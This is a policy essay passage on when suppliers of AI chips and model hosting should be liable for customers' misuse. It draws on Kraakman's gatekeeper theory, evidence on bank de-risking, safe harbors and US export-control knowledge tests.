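All four designs rely on the supplier to refuse some sales. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should make one party responsible for preventing another's wrongdoing. He thought it made sense if penalties don't deter the wrongdoer enough and the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect the wrongdoing at a reasonable cost and stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer tries other gatekeepers.

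The careless company's anonymous customers fit the first part of the theory well. Police may never find them, and the California seller loses little if they misuse a server it has already sold. It is less certain that the seller can stop them. Few companies make the best chips, so a buyer refused in California will find it hard to get them legally elsewhere, though a smuggler may still supply them. Refusing to provide an ordinary chatbot achieves much less, because the buyer can download a model instead.

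A chip seller, however, sees its buyer mainly at the time of sale and would have to pay for inspections afterward. A model's host sees every request, so it can notice misuse at little expense. In Kraakman's terms, a chip seller is mostly a "bouncer", who keeps wrongdoers out, while a model host can be a "chaperone", who watches over a continuing relationship. It therefore makes more sense to ask a host to act on what it sees during a contract than to demand a full security audit before the first request.

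### What banks did

Banks have had to screen customers for money laundering for decades, and critics accuse them of "de-risking", or dropping whole groups of customers instead of judging each one. In a 2015 World Bank survey, about half of the banking authorities and 75 percent of the large international banks reported a decline in correspondent banking relationships, in which one bank handles payments for another abroad. Rice, von Peter and Boar of the Bank for International Settlements found in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (2020) that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20 percent between 2011 and 2018.

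Two-thirds of US nonprofits working abroad reported banking problems in a 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, an American association of nonprofits. Delayed transfers were the most common complaint, and only about 6 percent reported closed accounts.

These figures don't measure how many refusals were mistakes. Some banks closed relationships because they were merging or losing money, and Rice and colleagues found larger declines in countries with weak controls on illicit finance, where more caution may have been justified. The nonprofits' difficulties were also self-reported. Still, one would expect banks to turn nonprofits away, because they send modest sums to dangerous places, so a bank earns little from them and has a lot to check. In the screening example, too, several harmless applicants were refused for each unfit one. Some chip sellers have already stopped supplying any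 data center with Chinese customers.

A safe harbor might reduce over-refusal. It protects suppliers from penalties if they take a specified step, such as selling only to certified buyers. If the careful Penang company had a certificate and the California seller knew that relying on it was a full defense, fear of a penalty would no longer be a reason to refuse. BIS's 2004 proposal on the definition of knowledge included a safe harbor for exporters.

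The protection should end when the seller learns something that contradicts the certificate. Otherwise a seller could supply a certified company without liability even after learning that the company's customer list had appeared on a criminal forum. Even a good safe harbor won't end all refusals, because legal risk is only part of the reason for them. The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) concluded that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions, and that the cost of compliance affected profitability. A certificate would therefore help a small buyer most if the seller felt able to rely on it instead of doing its own checks.

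### Why keep a test of knowledge?

A test of knowledge leaves most ordinary trade alone. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that data centers in places such as Europe can keep buying American chips for ordinary customers. Neither they nor BIS has to deal with an application for each order. Under a worldwide license requirement, officials would spend most of their time on buyers who pose no danger.

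A knowledge test also adapts faster than a list. If smugglers move from Malaysia to a country that BIS hasn't listed, the five-country requirement won't apply there until the Commerce Secretary designates it, but under a knowledge test a seller must stop as soon as it learns where the servers are really going. The test can also apply sooner when safeguards are missing, because the seller's engineer may notice months before the next inspection that the factory password is still in use.

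The claim about ordinary trade has become less true as BIS has added presumptions. Katten advises data centers to trace their customers' owners and to write contracts that ban restricted use and resale, with rights to audit, suspend and terminate. It advises lenders to add export controls to their checks. A European data center with no Chinese customers may have to do much of this to show that it has none. The presumptions close a gap that let sellers benefit from not asking questions, and the work they create is probably still less than getting a license for each shipment.

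A knowledge test is weakest where the first sign of trouble could be a disaster. If suppliers of anthrax only had to refuse laboratories they knew had broken locks, they might find out too late. For the few models or services that are comparably dangerous, certification before the sale is worth its cost, along with a knowledge test to cover what inspectors miss. Certification is probably not worth its cost for a single server with eight chips.
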